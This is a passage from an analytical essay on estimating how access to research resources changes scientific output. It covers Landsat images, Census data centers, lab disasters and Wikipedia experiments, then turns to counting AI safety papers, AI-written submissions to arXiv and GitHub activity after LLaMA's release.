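Nagaraj and colleagues also argue that cheaper data brought in new researchers who studied new places and subjects. After 1995, teams without a previous Landsat user studied 3,982 places that were new to Landsat research, compared with 1,965 for teams with one. Newcomers wrote more papers, which explains part of the gap, but each of their papers was also 15 percent more likely to introduce a new place. They also tended to live closer to what they studied. Outside the United States, the average distance between authors and newly studied places was 3,196 km, and Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that it would have been 5,799 km if experienced users had studied the same places. One Chinese study used Landsat images to track a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have overlooked.

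These comparisons don't use the difference between well-covered and poorly covered blocks, and Nagaraj and colleagues describe their estimates of geographic diversity as descriptive, not causal. Science was growing quickly in China and other middle-income countries in the 1990s, and that alone would have produced many newcomers with local interests. The evidence on entry is better for the engineered mice, because Murray and colleagues could compare them with mice whose licence terms hadn't changed.

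### Data centers that opened one at a time

The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual people and firms. An economist who wants to analyze them must get a project approved, pass a security check, swear an oath of confidentiality and work in a secure room that the data can't leave. At first, economists had to travel to the Bureau's headquarters near Washington. Between 1994 and 2019, the Bureau and its partners opened 31 secure rooms around the country, called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers.

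*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) followed 10,060 empirical economists from 1990 to 2019. It compared the change in economists' output after a center opened at their university with the change among economists who had no center. The regression has a constant for each economist and one for each year within each of seven tiers of university. In the latest version, from September 2024, a center on site raised the number of papers using the confidential data by about 0.006 per economist a year, more than doubling the average of 0.005. Publications in leading journals rose by 0.023 a year, or 18 percent.

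Direct use of the data can't explain most of the increase in publications. Even if every extra paper using the data had appeared in a leading journal, those papers would account for only about a quarter of the increase (0.006 out of 0.023). When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who ever used the data, the increase shrank by 21 to 25 percent. They attribute the rest to spillovers, in which economists near a center hear about the work done there, take up related questions and look for similar administrative records elsewhere.

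In support, they find gains only among economists who cite research from the centers, and only in departments where colleagues use the data. The first result is weak evidence, because economists who publish more have more opportunities to cite any given research, so grouping them by what they cite partly groups them by how much they published.

Another possibility is that the universities with new centers were improving anyway, since they had to compete for a grant to open one and an ambitious department is more likely to apply. But administrators told Nagaraj and Tranchero that the National Science Foundation, which awarded the grants, wanted to spread the centers evenly across the country. Stanford, for example, had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had a center nearby. Output also did not rise before the centers opened. The gains still appear when the comparison group is theorists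 at the same university, and when the affected group is economists at other universities in the same city, who are unlikely to have campaigned for the center. Together these checks make a general improvement at the host university an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against a shift of local money and attention toward applied economics. To test for such a shift, Nagaraj and Tranchero compared applied fields that need the data, such as labor economics, with applied fields that rarely do, such as development economics. The gains were larger in the fields that need the data, but this comparison has less statistical power.

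Following people rather than resources avoids counting a switch between projects as extra output. If an economist drops one project and does another with Census data, their total output stays the same, but a study of the dataset would record a new paper. However, leading journals print a limited number of articles, so an extra one from an economist in Boston may push out one from an economist in the comparison group. The 18 percent estimate could then be roughly right for each economist near a center even if the journals published no more articles in total. Articles might still get better, and output weighted by citations did rise by 25 to 35 percent.

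Whether the centers are worth their cost depends heavily on the spillovers. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that a center costs up to $185,000 a year and assign 77 percent of that to economics. They value a leading publication at $26,916, based on what universities implicitly pay for one in salaries. A center therefore needs about 5.3 extra publications a year to cover the economics share. At 0.023 extra publications per economist, that takes around 230 empirical economists, which fits Nagaraj and Tranchero's conclusion that a group of four or five universities can justify a center. If only papers that use the data counted, a center would need about 880 economists.

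The centers, unlike the cheaper Landsat images, have mostly served researchers who were already successful. In *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) identified 589 papers that used the data between 1991 and 2019. Of those papers, 59 percent had an author who had already published in one of the top five economics journals, compared with 38 percent of other papers. Travel and paperwork may be the reason. One administrator said that an hour's commute is enough to stop a researcher from applying, while a well-funded economist can send an assistant.

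The 2026 chapter also compares papers by the same author and reports that those with Census data were 50 percent more likely to appear in a top-five journal. This comparison controls for differences in ability between authors but not for their choice of project. Few economists would go through a security check for an idea they considered minor, so the 50 percent difference includes a selection effect like the one Furman and Stern had to separate out for cell lines.

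### When access starts at different dates

The centers opened at different times over 25 years, so the plain difference-in-differences regression partly uses early openings as controls for later ones. This biases the estimate if the effect of access keeps growing, as it did after cell lines were deposited.

Suppose units A and B both start at 10. Each gains 2 in its first year of access and 6 in total by its second year. A opens in year 1, B opens in year 2, and a third unit, C, never opens.

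| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Between years 0 and 1, A rises by 2 and B stays level, which gives the correct effect of 2. Between years 1 and 2, B rises by 2 and A by 4. If A serves as the control, the estimated effect of opening B is 2 − 4 = −2, although access helped both units in every year they had it. A regression on A and B alone, with a constant for each unit and each year, averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero.

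Adding C improves the estimate but doesn't fully correct it. The regression on all three units gives 2, while the true average over the three unit-years with access is (2 + 6 + 2)/3, or about 3.3.

Current estimators avoid the error by choosing the controls explicitly. The method of Callaway and Sant'Anna, which Nagaraj and Tranchero used as a check, works as follows:

1. Group the units by the date on which they gained access.
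2. For each group and each later year, take the change since the last year before access.
3. Subtract the change over the same period among units that have not yet gained access or never will.
4. Average the results, with weights that the researcher chooses.

In the example, A's first-year effect is 2, measured against B and C. Its second-year effect is 6, measured against C alone because B has opened by then. B's first-year effect is 2, measured against C. The average of the three effects is 3.3, which is correct. Without C, nobody could estimate A's second-year effect, because every unit would have access by then. The method still requires parallel trends between each group and its controls.

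Nagaraj and Tranchero's results held up under this method. This is unsurprising because about 79 percent of the economists they studied never had a center on site, which left plenty of valid comparisons. A study of a resource that eventually reaches everyone would have far fewer.

### Losing a resource

Two of the data centers closed, one at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004 and one at the research institute RTI International in 2018. Two closures are too few to study, and Nagaraj and Tranchero count economists who move away from a center as still having access. Their estimates therefore measure the effect of gaining access to a resource but not of losing it.

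Laboratory accidents provide evidence on the effects of losing research resources. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, searched news archives and incident reports for fires, floods, vandalism and equipment failures that destroyed research material. They excluded events in which scientists died or had apparently been careless. They also surveyed about 16,000 scientists to find out who had lost what, and 1,475 replied. The final sample had 102 events, mostly in North America and Western Europe, which damaged the laboratories of 244 lab heads. They matched each lab head to a scientist elsewhere with a similar field, career and publication record. Because these controls lost nothing, the staggered dates of the accidents do not bias the comparison, and a newer estimator by Sun and Abraham gave similar results.

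The affected lab heads published 16 percent less after the event, or 0.62 fewer papers a year, and showed no sign of recovery 15 years later. Lab heads in the same departments who suffered no damage published as much as their own controls, so general disruption or faulty matching is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall was concentrated in papers that listed the lab head as last author, the position that usually goes to the person who supplied the laboratory. Their first-author papers did not decline, although stress or lost motivation should have affected those too.

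The effect varied greatly with what the scientists had lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler distinguish generic equipment, which a laboratory can buy, from specialized material that its members made, such as engineered animals or home-built instruments. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, caused about $4 million of damage, but one of the scientists considered the worst loss to be genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. The table converts Baruffaldi and Gaessler's coefficients into percentage changes in publications, weighted by journal impact.

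| Loss | Change in weighted publications |
|---|---|
| All affected laboratories | −18% |
| Some specialized material, newer laboratory | −33% |
| Some specialized material, older laboratory | −16% |
| Generic equipment only | −6% (not significant) |
| Off-the-shelf equipment only, oldest third of laboratories | +63% |

The result in the last row is less surprising given that insurers and universities often replaced old equipment with new. Lab heads who lost specialized material in older laboratories also shifted the most toward new topics, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that the loss freed some of them from work that was no longer productive.

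The overall fall is well established, but how it varied with a laboratory's age and ownership of specialized material is less certain. These characteristics were not randomly assigned, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler say that the differences don't have a causal interpretation. The heads of older laboratories, for instance, may have had more money or more collaborators to help them recover. The sample may also overrepresent serious cases, since colleagues are more likely to remember a fire that ended somebody's research program. But most of the news reports appeared within ten days of the event, before anyone knew the long-term effect, and the events that Baruffaldi and Gaessler dropped for lack of information looked similar to the ones they kept.

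*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016), an earlier study, found no lasting harm from physical losses at universities bombed in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only in the short run. Losing 10 percent of the scientists, through dismissals in Nazi Germany, reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations and had lasting effects. The two studies' findings on physical losses probably differ partly because Waldinger measured departments, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. A department can rebuild and hire someone whose work doesn't depend on what was destroyed, so it may recover even if the person who lost 14 years of genetic strains never does.

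Losing access to a resource also may not reverse the effect of gaining it. Suppose a team publishes 10 papers a year, and a new dataset gradually raises this to 12 as the team learns to use it. If the dataset later disappears, the team might fall to 8 because it has let its old methods lapse, or only to 11 because it has kept the skills it learned. A study of the opening would correctly estimate the effect of gaining access as 2 papers a year, and a study of the closure would correctly estimate the effect of losing it as 4 or 1.

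Closing a data center would probably undo only part of the gain from opening it, at least for some years, because most of the estimated gain came through new questions and methods that economists could keep using. Losing custom-made mice would probably do more damage, since years of work depend on them and no supplier stocks a replacement. The timing differs too. Use of the Census data took three to five years to level off after a center opened, while the lab heads' output fell at once. Funders therefore need estimates of gains when deciding whether to build a resource, and estimates of losses when deciding whether to stop funding an existing one.

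The accidents destroyed private material, not shared resources. If the scientists in Santa Cruz had deposited copies of their strains in a public collection, they could have ordered replacements, and their loss might have been more like the loss of generic equipment. Furman and Stern's citation counts don't include this possible benefit of collections. Baruffaldi and Gaessler did not test for it, but a reasonable next step would be to compare affected laboratories that had deposited their material with those that had not.

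### Random assignment

Researchers using any of these cases have to argue that the clouds, grant committees or fires were unrelated to how research would have developed anyway. Researchers who control access can avoid having to make this argument by assigning access at random. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) commissioned experts to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, then posted a random half and held back the rest. The two halves differ only by chance, so comparing them doesn't require assuming parallel trends or finding matched controls.

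Thompson and Hanley measured the articles' influence by wording rather than citations, because only about 0.01 percent of scientific papers cite Wikipedia and universities tell their members not to. They searched the full text of papers in 5,215 journals for language resembling their articles, including the held-back ones, which had to be written for this comparison. The language of the posted articles turned up more often. Readers opened the average new chemistry article tens of thousands of times in the months after posting; MIT CSAIL, the university laboratory where Thompson works, reports an average of 4,400 views a month. Thompson and Hanley estimate that the average new chemistry article changed the text of hundreds of related papers. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the effect at about one in every 300 words of related papers.

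Each commissioned article cited scientific papers, so the experiment also randomized which references were posted. Papers cited in the posted articles gained citations. Thompson and Hanley compare this with a natural experiment by Phillips and colleagues on a strike at the *New York Times*. During the strike, journalists kept writing about medical studies, but the newspaper never printed the articles, which created an accidental control group. Publicity from printed coverage gave studies 72.8 percent more citations in their first year.

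Thompson and Hanley changed their account of who benefits between versions of the paper. In 2017, they wrote that people without access to journals benefited disproportionately. In the later version, they report the strongest influence among researchers in the richest quarter of countries, and some effect in middle-income countries. They now suggest that scientists use Wikipedia as a guide to the literature, which helps most if they can then open the papers. A free summary seems to complement journal access more than replace it.

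Random assignment shows that the articles caused the change in wording, but not whether they changed any research. The wording of a chemist's paper could change in the same way whether the chemist borrowed a clear explanation for the introduction or learned of a reaction and tried it. The estimate could also be too large if chemists who read about a posted topic wrote about it instead of a held-back one, since the comparison would then count both the treated group's gain and the control group's loss.

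Thompson and Hanley also measured the effect of adding an article to a site with 500 million visitors a month. A new encyclopedia with the same articles would have had few readers, so the result is little help in estimating the value of building one. An experiment that placed a random half of a set of new datasets in a popular library would have the same limitation. Because Thompson and Hanley randomized topics, not people, they can't tell whether any scientist accomplished more. To find that out, researchers would have to randomize scientists' access to a resource, for example through a lottery for computing time.

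## New research, displaced research and relabelled research

A lottery for computing time would show whether the winners published more, but not what they gave up to do so. "More research" can mean several things. Suppose a new alignment testbed attracts 15 papers in its first year. Without it, ten of those papers would have used an older safety testbed, three would have been about image recognition instead, and two would not have been written at all.

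- The testbed gains 15 papers.
- Safety research gains 5, because ten of the 15 would have been safety papers anyway.
- Research as a whole gains 2.
- The gain in useful knowledge could be almost anything. It is zero if the papers are poor. It could be large even if all 15 replaced other papers, because readers can compare results from one shared testbed more easily than results from 15 home-made ones.

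A funder of safety research presumably wants to know the gain to the field, and ideally the gain in knowledge, rather than the gain to the testbed. Inferring one of these gains from another requires an extra assumption. For example, Williams's 1,400 lost publications are a loss to science only if there was no displacement.

### A gain of 35 percent without a new paper

Suppose researchers write 100 papers a year with each of two testbeds. The owner of one opens it to everyone, 15 papers move across, and the counts become 115 and 85. Difference-in-differences on a proportional scale gives

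$$\frac{115/100}{85/100} = \frac{1.15}{0.85} \approx 1.35$$

This looks like a gain of 35 percent, but the total was 200 papers before and is still 200.

The calculation uses the comparison testbed to estimate what would have happened without the opening. $y_2(0)$ is the number of papers on the comparison testbed if the other testbed stays closed, and $y_2(1)$ is the number if it opens. The calculation requires $y_2(0)$, which is 100, but the researcher observes only $y_2(1)$, which is 85. The two are equal if opening one testbed has no effect on the other. Statisticians call this assumption no interference between units, and difference-in-differences requires both it and parallel trends.

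The error depends on where the 15 extra papers come from.

| Source of the extra papers | Opened testbed | Comparison testbed | Estimated gain | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new | 115 | 100 | 15% | +15 |
| Half new, half from the comparison testbed | 115 | 92.5 | 24% | +7.5 |
| All from the comparison testbed | 115 | 85 | 35% | 0 |
| All from a third testbed outside the study | 115 | 100 | 15% | 0 |
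| All new, and they inspire 10 on the comparison testbed | 115 | 110 | 5% | +25 |

As more papers move from the comparison testbed to the opened one, the estimate rises even though the real gain shrinks. If the papers move from a testbed outside the study, the data look the same as if all 15 papers were new, so no analysis of these two testbeds can distinguish the two cases. If opening the testbed also helps research on the comparison testbed, the estimate is too low.

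When the comparison group is large, displacement causes little error in the estimate, but it can still occur. In the mouse study, the 130 articles on Cre-lox and Onco mice had roughly 14 citations a year each, so a gain of 30 percent comes to about 550 citations a year. The comparison group, 1,895 articles on knock-out mice, had roughly 21 each, or about 40,000 a year in total. Even if every extra citation had been diverted from the comparison group, that group would have lost only about 1.4 percent of its citations. The 30 percent estimate could therefore be right for the mice whose licence terms changed even if there was no additional research overall.

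One way to reduce interference is to choose distant controls, whose users are unlikely to switch. Few people who study deception in language models would otherwise have worked on robot arms, so a robotics testbed would lose few users when a language-model testbed opens. But interest in language models has grown for many reasons besides the new testbed, so the parallel-trends assumption is hard to defend for such different subjects. That assumption is usually most believable for close substitutes, which are also the most likely to lose users.

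Another remedy is to compare the total number of papers in whole fields. In the 115 and 85 example, the combined count is flat, so a comparison with another field would correctly find no gain. But one resource is small relative to a field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted 1,282 safety papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2025. Fifteen extra papers would be 1.2 percent of that, while chance alone would move such a count by about 36 papers a year (the square root of 1,282). Comparing field totals can therefore detect the effect of something as large as a major model release, but probably not the effect of one testbed.

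Researchers can also look directly at the resources most likely to lose users.

### Furman and Stern's substitution test

Furman and Stern ran such a test on the cell lines that moved to ATCC. They considered two kinds of switching. In citation substitution, biologists cite the article in ATCC's catalog instead of another article that reports the same knowledge. In materials substitution, they switch to ATCC's cell line from a similar one, such as a mutated version that laboratories had been passing around. Either could raise citations to the articles linked to the moved cell lines without producing more or better research.

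A laboratory often develops several versions of a material, so its other articles are an obvious place to look for losses. For each moved article, Furman and Stern took the 40 articles that the National Library of Medicine's similarity algorithm ranked closest. From these they picked the highest-ranked one with the same last or first author. If there was none, they picked the highest-ranked one with several of the same middle authors.

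Citations to these related articles rose by 75 percent after the deposit, with a rough 95 percent interval of 22 to 150 percent. Citations to the moved articles rose by 125 percent. It is therefore very unlikely that biologists were mainly switching their citations from one of a laboratory's articles to another. Furman and Stern also checked 30 of the closest articles by hand. More than two-thirds reported related research by the same authors, and only about four to six used the deposited material. Furman and Stern suggest that a deposit draws attention to a laboratory's wider work.

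The test did not include citations to other laboratories' articles, so it would miss cases where a biologist ordered a Salk Institute line from ATCC and stopped using a rival group's line. Furman and Stern reply that the materials were specialized and had few close substitutes outside their own collections. But in that case the closest substitutes moved to ATCC as well, and some of the related articles may describe them. A rise in citations to those articles would be a further effect of deposit, and would be little evidence about materials that stayed outside ATCC.

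The 75 percent could also come from growing interest in these laboratories' subjects, which is a problem for the main estimate too. If growing interest explains all of it, the deposit raised citations by only 29 percent (2.25/1.75 = 1.29). That is a pessimistic reading, since some attention probably did spill over from the catalog. A researcher could test these explanations by adding up citations to every cell line for a given type of tumor, whichever laboratory made it. Displacement between lines would leave that total unchanged. Growing interest in the subject would raise it both before and after the deposit, while new research caused by the collection would raise it only afterwards.

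### How researchers count safety papers

Counting the papers in a field requires deciding which ones belong to it, and AI safety has no main journal or standard subject category to settle that. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* covers English-language research of all kinds. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, and Silva counted only conference papers.

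| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles, 2018–2023 | Making AI work as intended with little harm, including robustness, explainability and bias | About 45,000 (2%) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues, 2020–2025 | Making advanced AI robust, reliable and well-behaved | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
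| Silva | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2,182 (3%) |

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains how the broad count works. Staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote automatic rules, kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time when they predicted a label, and trained a classifier on the results. The 74 percent is a minimum for each rule, not the accuracy of the finished classifier. ETO gives publication year as an example of what the rules could use. Using the year may help to classify single articles, but it would make the classifier a poor measure of growth, since it may count a 2023 article as safety research partly because of its date.

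ETO's figures have also changed between versions. About 30 percent of the 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. ETO's *AI safety*, a later set of tables, gives 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. Dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have raised the number in a growing field, so the underlying data or the classifier has probably changed. Studies of a release that use these counts should take every year from the same version.

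Roytburg and Miller began with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41 percent. They therefore had a language model read the title and abstract of each paper that matched a keyword. In a check of 120 cases, the model's decisions matched one human annotator's in 91 percent and another's in 94 percent.

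Silva used language models to classify the papers in two passes. The first screened every title and abstract, and the second, with longer instructions, judged whether safety was one of the paper's main goals or only a side note. Silva then repeated both passes on samples with a different model and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for whether the first pass should keep a paper as safety or ethics research, but only 0.46 for whether the concern was central. A human reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases about centrality, but in only 12 of 30 about the first pass. In the other 18, the original model had kept papers it should have dropped.

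These errors matter less than the choice of definition. Silva's first pass put only 27 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research in the same class. It put 31 percent under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. An estimate of how much a resource increased "safety research" could easily change with the definition, even if neither classifier made mistakes.

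The counts are also poorly suited to measuring the effects of testbeds. Under ETO's rules, an article that stresses gains on a benchmark is less likely to count as safety research, although a successful safety benchmark will lead to many such articles. Silva left out workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The remaining papers include only three on model organisms, which are models deliberately given flaws for study, and two on control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to cause harm. A new testbed in either area could double the research in that area without noticeably changing the total.

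### Relabelled, unpublished and capability research

Authors can relabel the same work as safety research by describing it differently. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers in Silva's data between 2020 and 2025, and that popularity gives authors a reason to mention safety. Silva's test of whether safety is central to a paper offers some protection, and it removed 990 of the 3,172 papers that the first pass had classed as safety. But Silva worked only from titles and abstracts, as did Roytburg and Miller, so neither study could detect an author who had rewritten the whole abstract around safety without changing the experiments.

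A small change in the work can also change its label. Silva counts research on attacks that fool an AI system as reliability research if the system is a narrow image classifier, and as safety research if it is a large language model. The rule is sensible because the language model can do more damage. But if a group that has attacked image classifiers for years tries the same method on a newly released open-weight language model, there is one more safety paper and one fewer reliability paper, even though the group is asking much the same question.

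Counting papers under both a narrow and a broad definition would help to detect relabelling. Suppose there are 60 safety papers and 140 reliability papers before a release, and 90 and 110 after it. The narrow count, which includes only safety papers, has risen by half, but the broad count, which includes both kinds, is still 200. The growth therefore came from relabelling or from people changing subject. A reader would have to compare the researchers' old and new experiments to find out which.

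ETO's count omits research that isn't public, and companies have commercial and security reasons to keep some safety work private. If a company releases a model and academics then publish a weakness that its staff already knew about, the count rises by one, although the finding is new only to the public. If the company hires those academics and they stop publishing, the count falls even though they may be doing more safety research than before.

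Funders may also care about capability research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Suppose the release of a model raises the number of safety papers that use it or its rivals from 50 to 65, and the number of capability papers from 500 to 700. Safety research has grown by 30 percent and capability research by 40 percent, so safety's share has fallen from 9.1 to 8.5 percent. Some funders would welcome the 15 extra safety papers, and others would think they don't justify 200 extra capability papers. Either way, a study should report both numbers, which a combined measure such as GitHub activity doesn't separate. On ETO's broad count, safety is about 2 percent of AI research, so a resource that raised all AI research by the same percentage would add about 49 other papers for each safety paper.

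### Papers that AI helps to write

AI tools have made papers easier to produce, so a paper is now weaker evidence of research effort. Contaldi (2026) studied monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. An AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft. Submissions had grown by about 9 percent a year for three decades. The growth rate jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after the release of models that can work for long periods with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, papers outside computer science were 17 percent above their trend, and mathematics papers were 27 percent above theirs. The number of single-author mathematics papers rose by 70 percent within a year.

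The timing alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, but differences between fields also suggest it was. Growth in theoretical particle physics rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics fell from 14 to 11 percent. An AI agent can draft a theory paper, but experimental work still needs a particle accelerator. The contrast is less clear when Contaldi compares each field with its own earlier trend. Both fields are about 15 percent above trend, though the experimental field's trend is noisy.

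Contaldi found no jump in arXiv's categories for AI and for language processing, where many safety papers appear. This is only mildly reassuring, because the method detects growth above the earlier trend. The number of papers in the AI category had been growing by 47 percent a year, and it grew by 43 percent in 2026. If growth in human-written papers slowed, AI-written papers could have made up the difference without causing a jump.

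A comparison group can also hide part of an effect if it was exposed to the same cause. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, found that mathematics listings from January to August 2026 were 37 percent above the level projected from their trend before late 2022. They then built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other arXiv subjects that had closely followed mathematics until the end of 2025. Mathematics listings exceeded this control by only 11.9 percent. AI tools were available in the other subjects too, so the smaller figure mostly measures how much more mathematics was affected. Nee and colleagues accept that their method identifies the anomaly but not the share of it that AI caused.

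Estimates for individual authors have a different weakness. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scientists who adopt language models post 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Contaldi describes a challenge to this result. The study dates adoption from the first month in which software detects AI writing in one of an author's abstracts. An author who posts five abstracts in a month is more likely to be flagged than an author who posts one, so the recorded adoption date tends to coincide with a burst of output. The same rule produces an apparent effect even with made-up adoption dates.

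If AI raised all paper counts by the same proportion, difference-in-differences on a proportional scale would be unaffected. With 20 percent more papers on each testbed, the 115 and 85 become 138 and 102, and the ratio is still 1.35. But the increases are unlikely to be equal. An AI agent can download an open-weight model, run a standard benchmark and write up the scores overnight, while a person still has to apply and sign an agreement to use a restricted model. Opening a resource could therefore cause a real increase in papers but a much smaller increase in knowledge. Some of the extra papers will be good, but we can't tell how many from the count.

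Rules meant to limit the number of submissions also distort paper counts. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person only two new submissions a month. It had already begun to enforce its rules on computer-science reviews and position papers more strictly, as 404 Media reported. Reviews are easy to leave out of a count, and there is good reason to do so, because *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) found that they grew rapidly across all of computer science between 2020 and 2024. The monthly limit is harder to correct for, because it affects the most prolific authors, who may also be the quickest to use a new resource.

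### Outcomes that are harder to inflate

Paper counts can be improved at modest cost. Researchers should fix the definition of safety before looking at the effect of a release, and they should remove dates and the names of resources before anyone classifies a paper. They should also check a random sample by hand in every period, including papers that the classifier rejected. The corrected count is

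$$\text{true papers} = \text{labelled papers} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of labelled papers that are safety research, and recall is the share of safety papers that the classifier finds. Suppose the labelled count rises from 100 to 130 after a release, while precision falls from 0.9 to 0.7 because more authors use safety vocabulary. If recall stays at 0.9, the actual number of safety papers rises only from 100 to about 101. A single accuracy figure for the whole period would not show that nearly all of the increase came from mislabelled papers.

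Measuring displacement requires a different outcome. Researchers could count everything that a fixed group of scientists writes, as Nagaraj and Tranchero did with economists' publications. It would be better to ask how those scientists spend their time, because AI can help a person write more papers but can't add hours to their week. A confidential survey could also include company staff who don't publish. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) partly does this by counting organizations and full-time staff, but one reader thought it missed dozens of organizations, and job titles can change as easily as abstracts. Hours also measure effort, so they wouldn't show the benefit of a testbed that lets the same people learn more in the same time.

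To measure useful knowledge, someone has to test the results. For example, an independent group could train ten new models with hidden goals each year, keep them secret, and record how many of the goals the best published methods can find. A rise from three to six would be progress, regardless of how many papers were published or how they were labelled. The secret models would have to differ from those in any public testbed, or the test would reward methods that work only on the testbed's own examples. Because a popular testbed for hidden goals may draw researchers away from other problems, such as models that deliberately underperform, the group would also need to test progress on those problems.

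## Releases that reach everyone at once: evidence on open AI models

Even with a good outcome measure, researchers still have to show that a particular release improved the outcome. For the cell lines, genes and mice, economists could find similar items to which access had not changed. Finding a comparison is harder for an open-weight model, because the developer usually posts the weights for everyone on the same day.

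Suppose a researcher counts the papers that many research groups write each year and wants to know the effect of one model's release. Every group gains access at once, so the difference-in-differences regression loses its comparison group:

$$y_{it} = a_i + t_t + b\,\text{post}_t + e_{it}$$

Here $\text{post}_t$ equals 1 for every group in the years after the release. The year effects $t_t$ let each year have any level, so they can completely absorb the release's effect. If every group goes from 10 papers to 13, the data fit equally well with $b = 3$ and no change in the year effects, $b = 0$ and a rise of 3, or $b = 5$ and a fall of 2. Removing the year effects gives a single estimate, but $b$ is then the whole change from before to after the release, including the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

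Only differences in exposure can identify an effect. The researcher replaces $\text{post}_t$ with a term that varies between groups:

$$y_{it} = a_i + t_t + b\,(\text{exposure}_i \times \text{post}_t) + e_{it}$$

Exposure measures how much the release could matter to a group, for example the share of its earlier papers that used language models. The coefficient $b$ is the extra change in a fully exposed group compared with an unexposed one. Nagaraj and colleagues used a similar method to study Landsat images, which became cheaper for everyone but were more useful in places with many clear pictures.

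This $b$ leaves out any gain that all groups share. Suppose a release adds 2 papers a year to every group's output, plus 5 times the group's exposure. A group with an exposure of 0.8 gains 6 papers and one with an exposure of 0.2 gains 3. The regression correctly estimates $b = 5$, which implies an average gain of 2.5, but the true average is 4.5. The year effects absorb the other 2, and the data would look the same if something other than the release had caused them.

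Exposure also has to be unrelated to how the groups would have changed without the release. This is hard to satisfy in AI, because the groups most exposed to a new model are usually also the most exposed to other developments in the field.

Comparing research on open models with research on closed ones doesn't solve the problem, because companies choose which models to open. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) studied 86 language models using their actual or estimated scores on MMLU, a 100-point test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Comparing research on the two groups would therefore partly measure how good the models were.

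### LLaMA and activity on GitHub

Habibi also measured what happened after Meta made the weights of its language model LLaMA available to researchers, an important release that took place on 24 February 2023 under a non-commercial licence. Papers take too long to appear for a study of such a fast-moving period, so Habibi used weekly activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This activity includes changes to code (called commits), code reviews and reports of problems.

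The exposed group was about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code repositories of papers on language models, excluding Meta employees. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects not directly related to AI, such as the game engine Godot. The data cover 21 weeks, but the main estimates leave out Week 0, the first seven days after the release.

The outcome is each person's activity relative to their own average before the release:

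$$y_{it} = \frac{c_{it} - \bar{c}_{i,\text{pre}}}{\bar{c}_{i,\text{pre}}}$$

Here $c_{it}$ is the number of contributions the person made in week $t$. Someone who went from 4 contributions a week to 6 has a score of 0.5. The study includes only people who made at least one contribution before the release, since the ratio would otherwise be undefined.

| Version | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 120% |
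| Separate linear trend for each group | 134% |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | 111% |
| Academics only | 135% |
| Industry only | 89% |
| Daily data, ending before GPT-4 | 34% |
| Daily data, ending before GPT-4, with separate trends | 62% |

The synthetic version gives more weight to comparison users whose earlier activity followed a similar pattern to that of the language-model researchers. The baseline estimate has a 95 percent interval of roughly 82 to 159 percent. Habibi summarises the results as an increase of 40 to 140 percent, although some estimates from daily data are lower, at 34 percent for everyone and 31 percent for academics.

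These figures average each person's percentage change, and Benatia and colleagues illustrated that such an average can be larger than the percentage rise in the total. For example, someone who goes from 0.2 contributions a week to 1 has a rise of 400 percent.

Habibi also analysed the raw counts and found a much smaller increase. Language-model researchers made 0.78 more contributions a week than expected, and the Poisson estimate is 1.133. The table doesn't show whether this is a rate ratio or its logarithm. If it is a logarithm, activity tripled from a base of fewer than 0.4 contributions a week. If it is a rate ratio, the base was about 6 a week, which is much more believable for people who write research code. Total contributions therefore probably rose by about 13 percent, and the figure of 120 percent is due in large part to people who had previously done little on GitHub.

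Commits to public repositories are a better measure of open research, and they rose less. The estimated increase is 0.37 for everyone, 0.43 for academics and 0.27 for people in industry, and only the industry estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The unit is probably commits per week rather than a percentage change, because the regression includes all 11,212 people and a percentage change can't be calculated for someone with no earlier public commits. The academic and industry estimates are close enough that the true effects may be the same.

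### Other explanations for the rise

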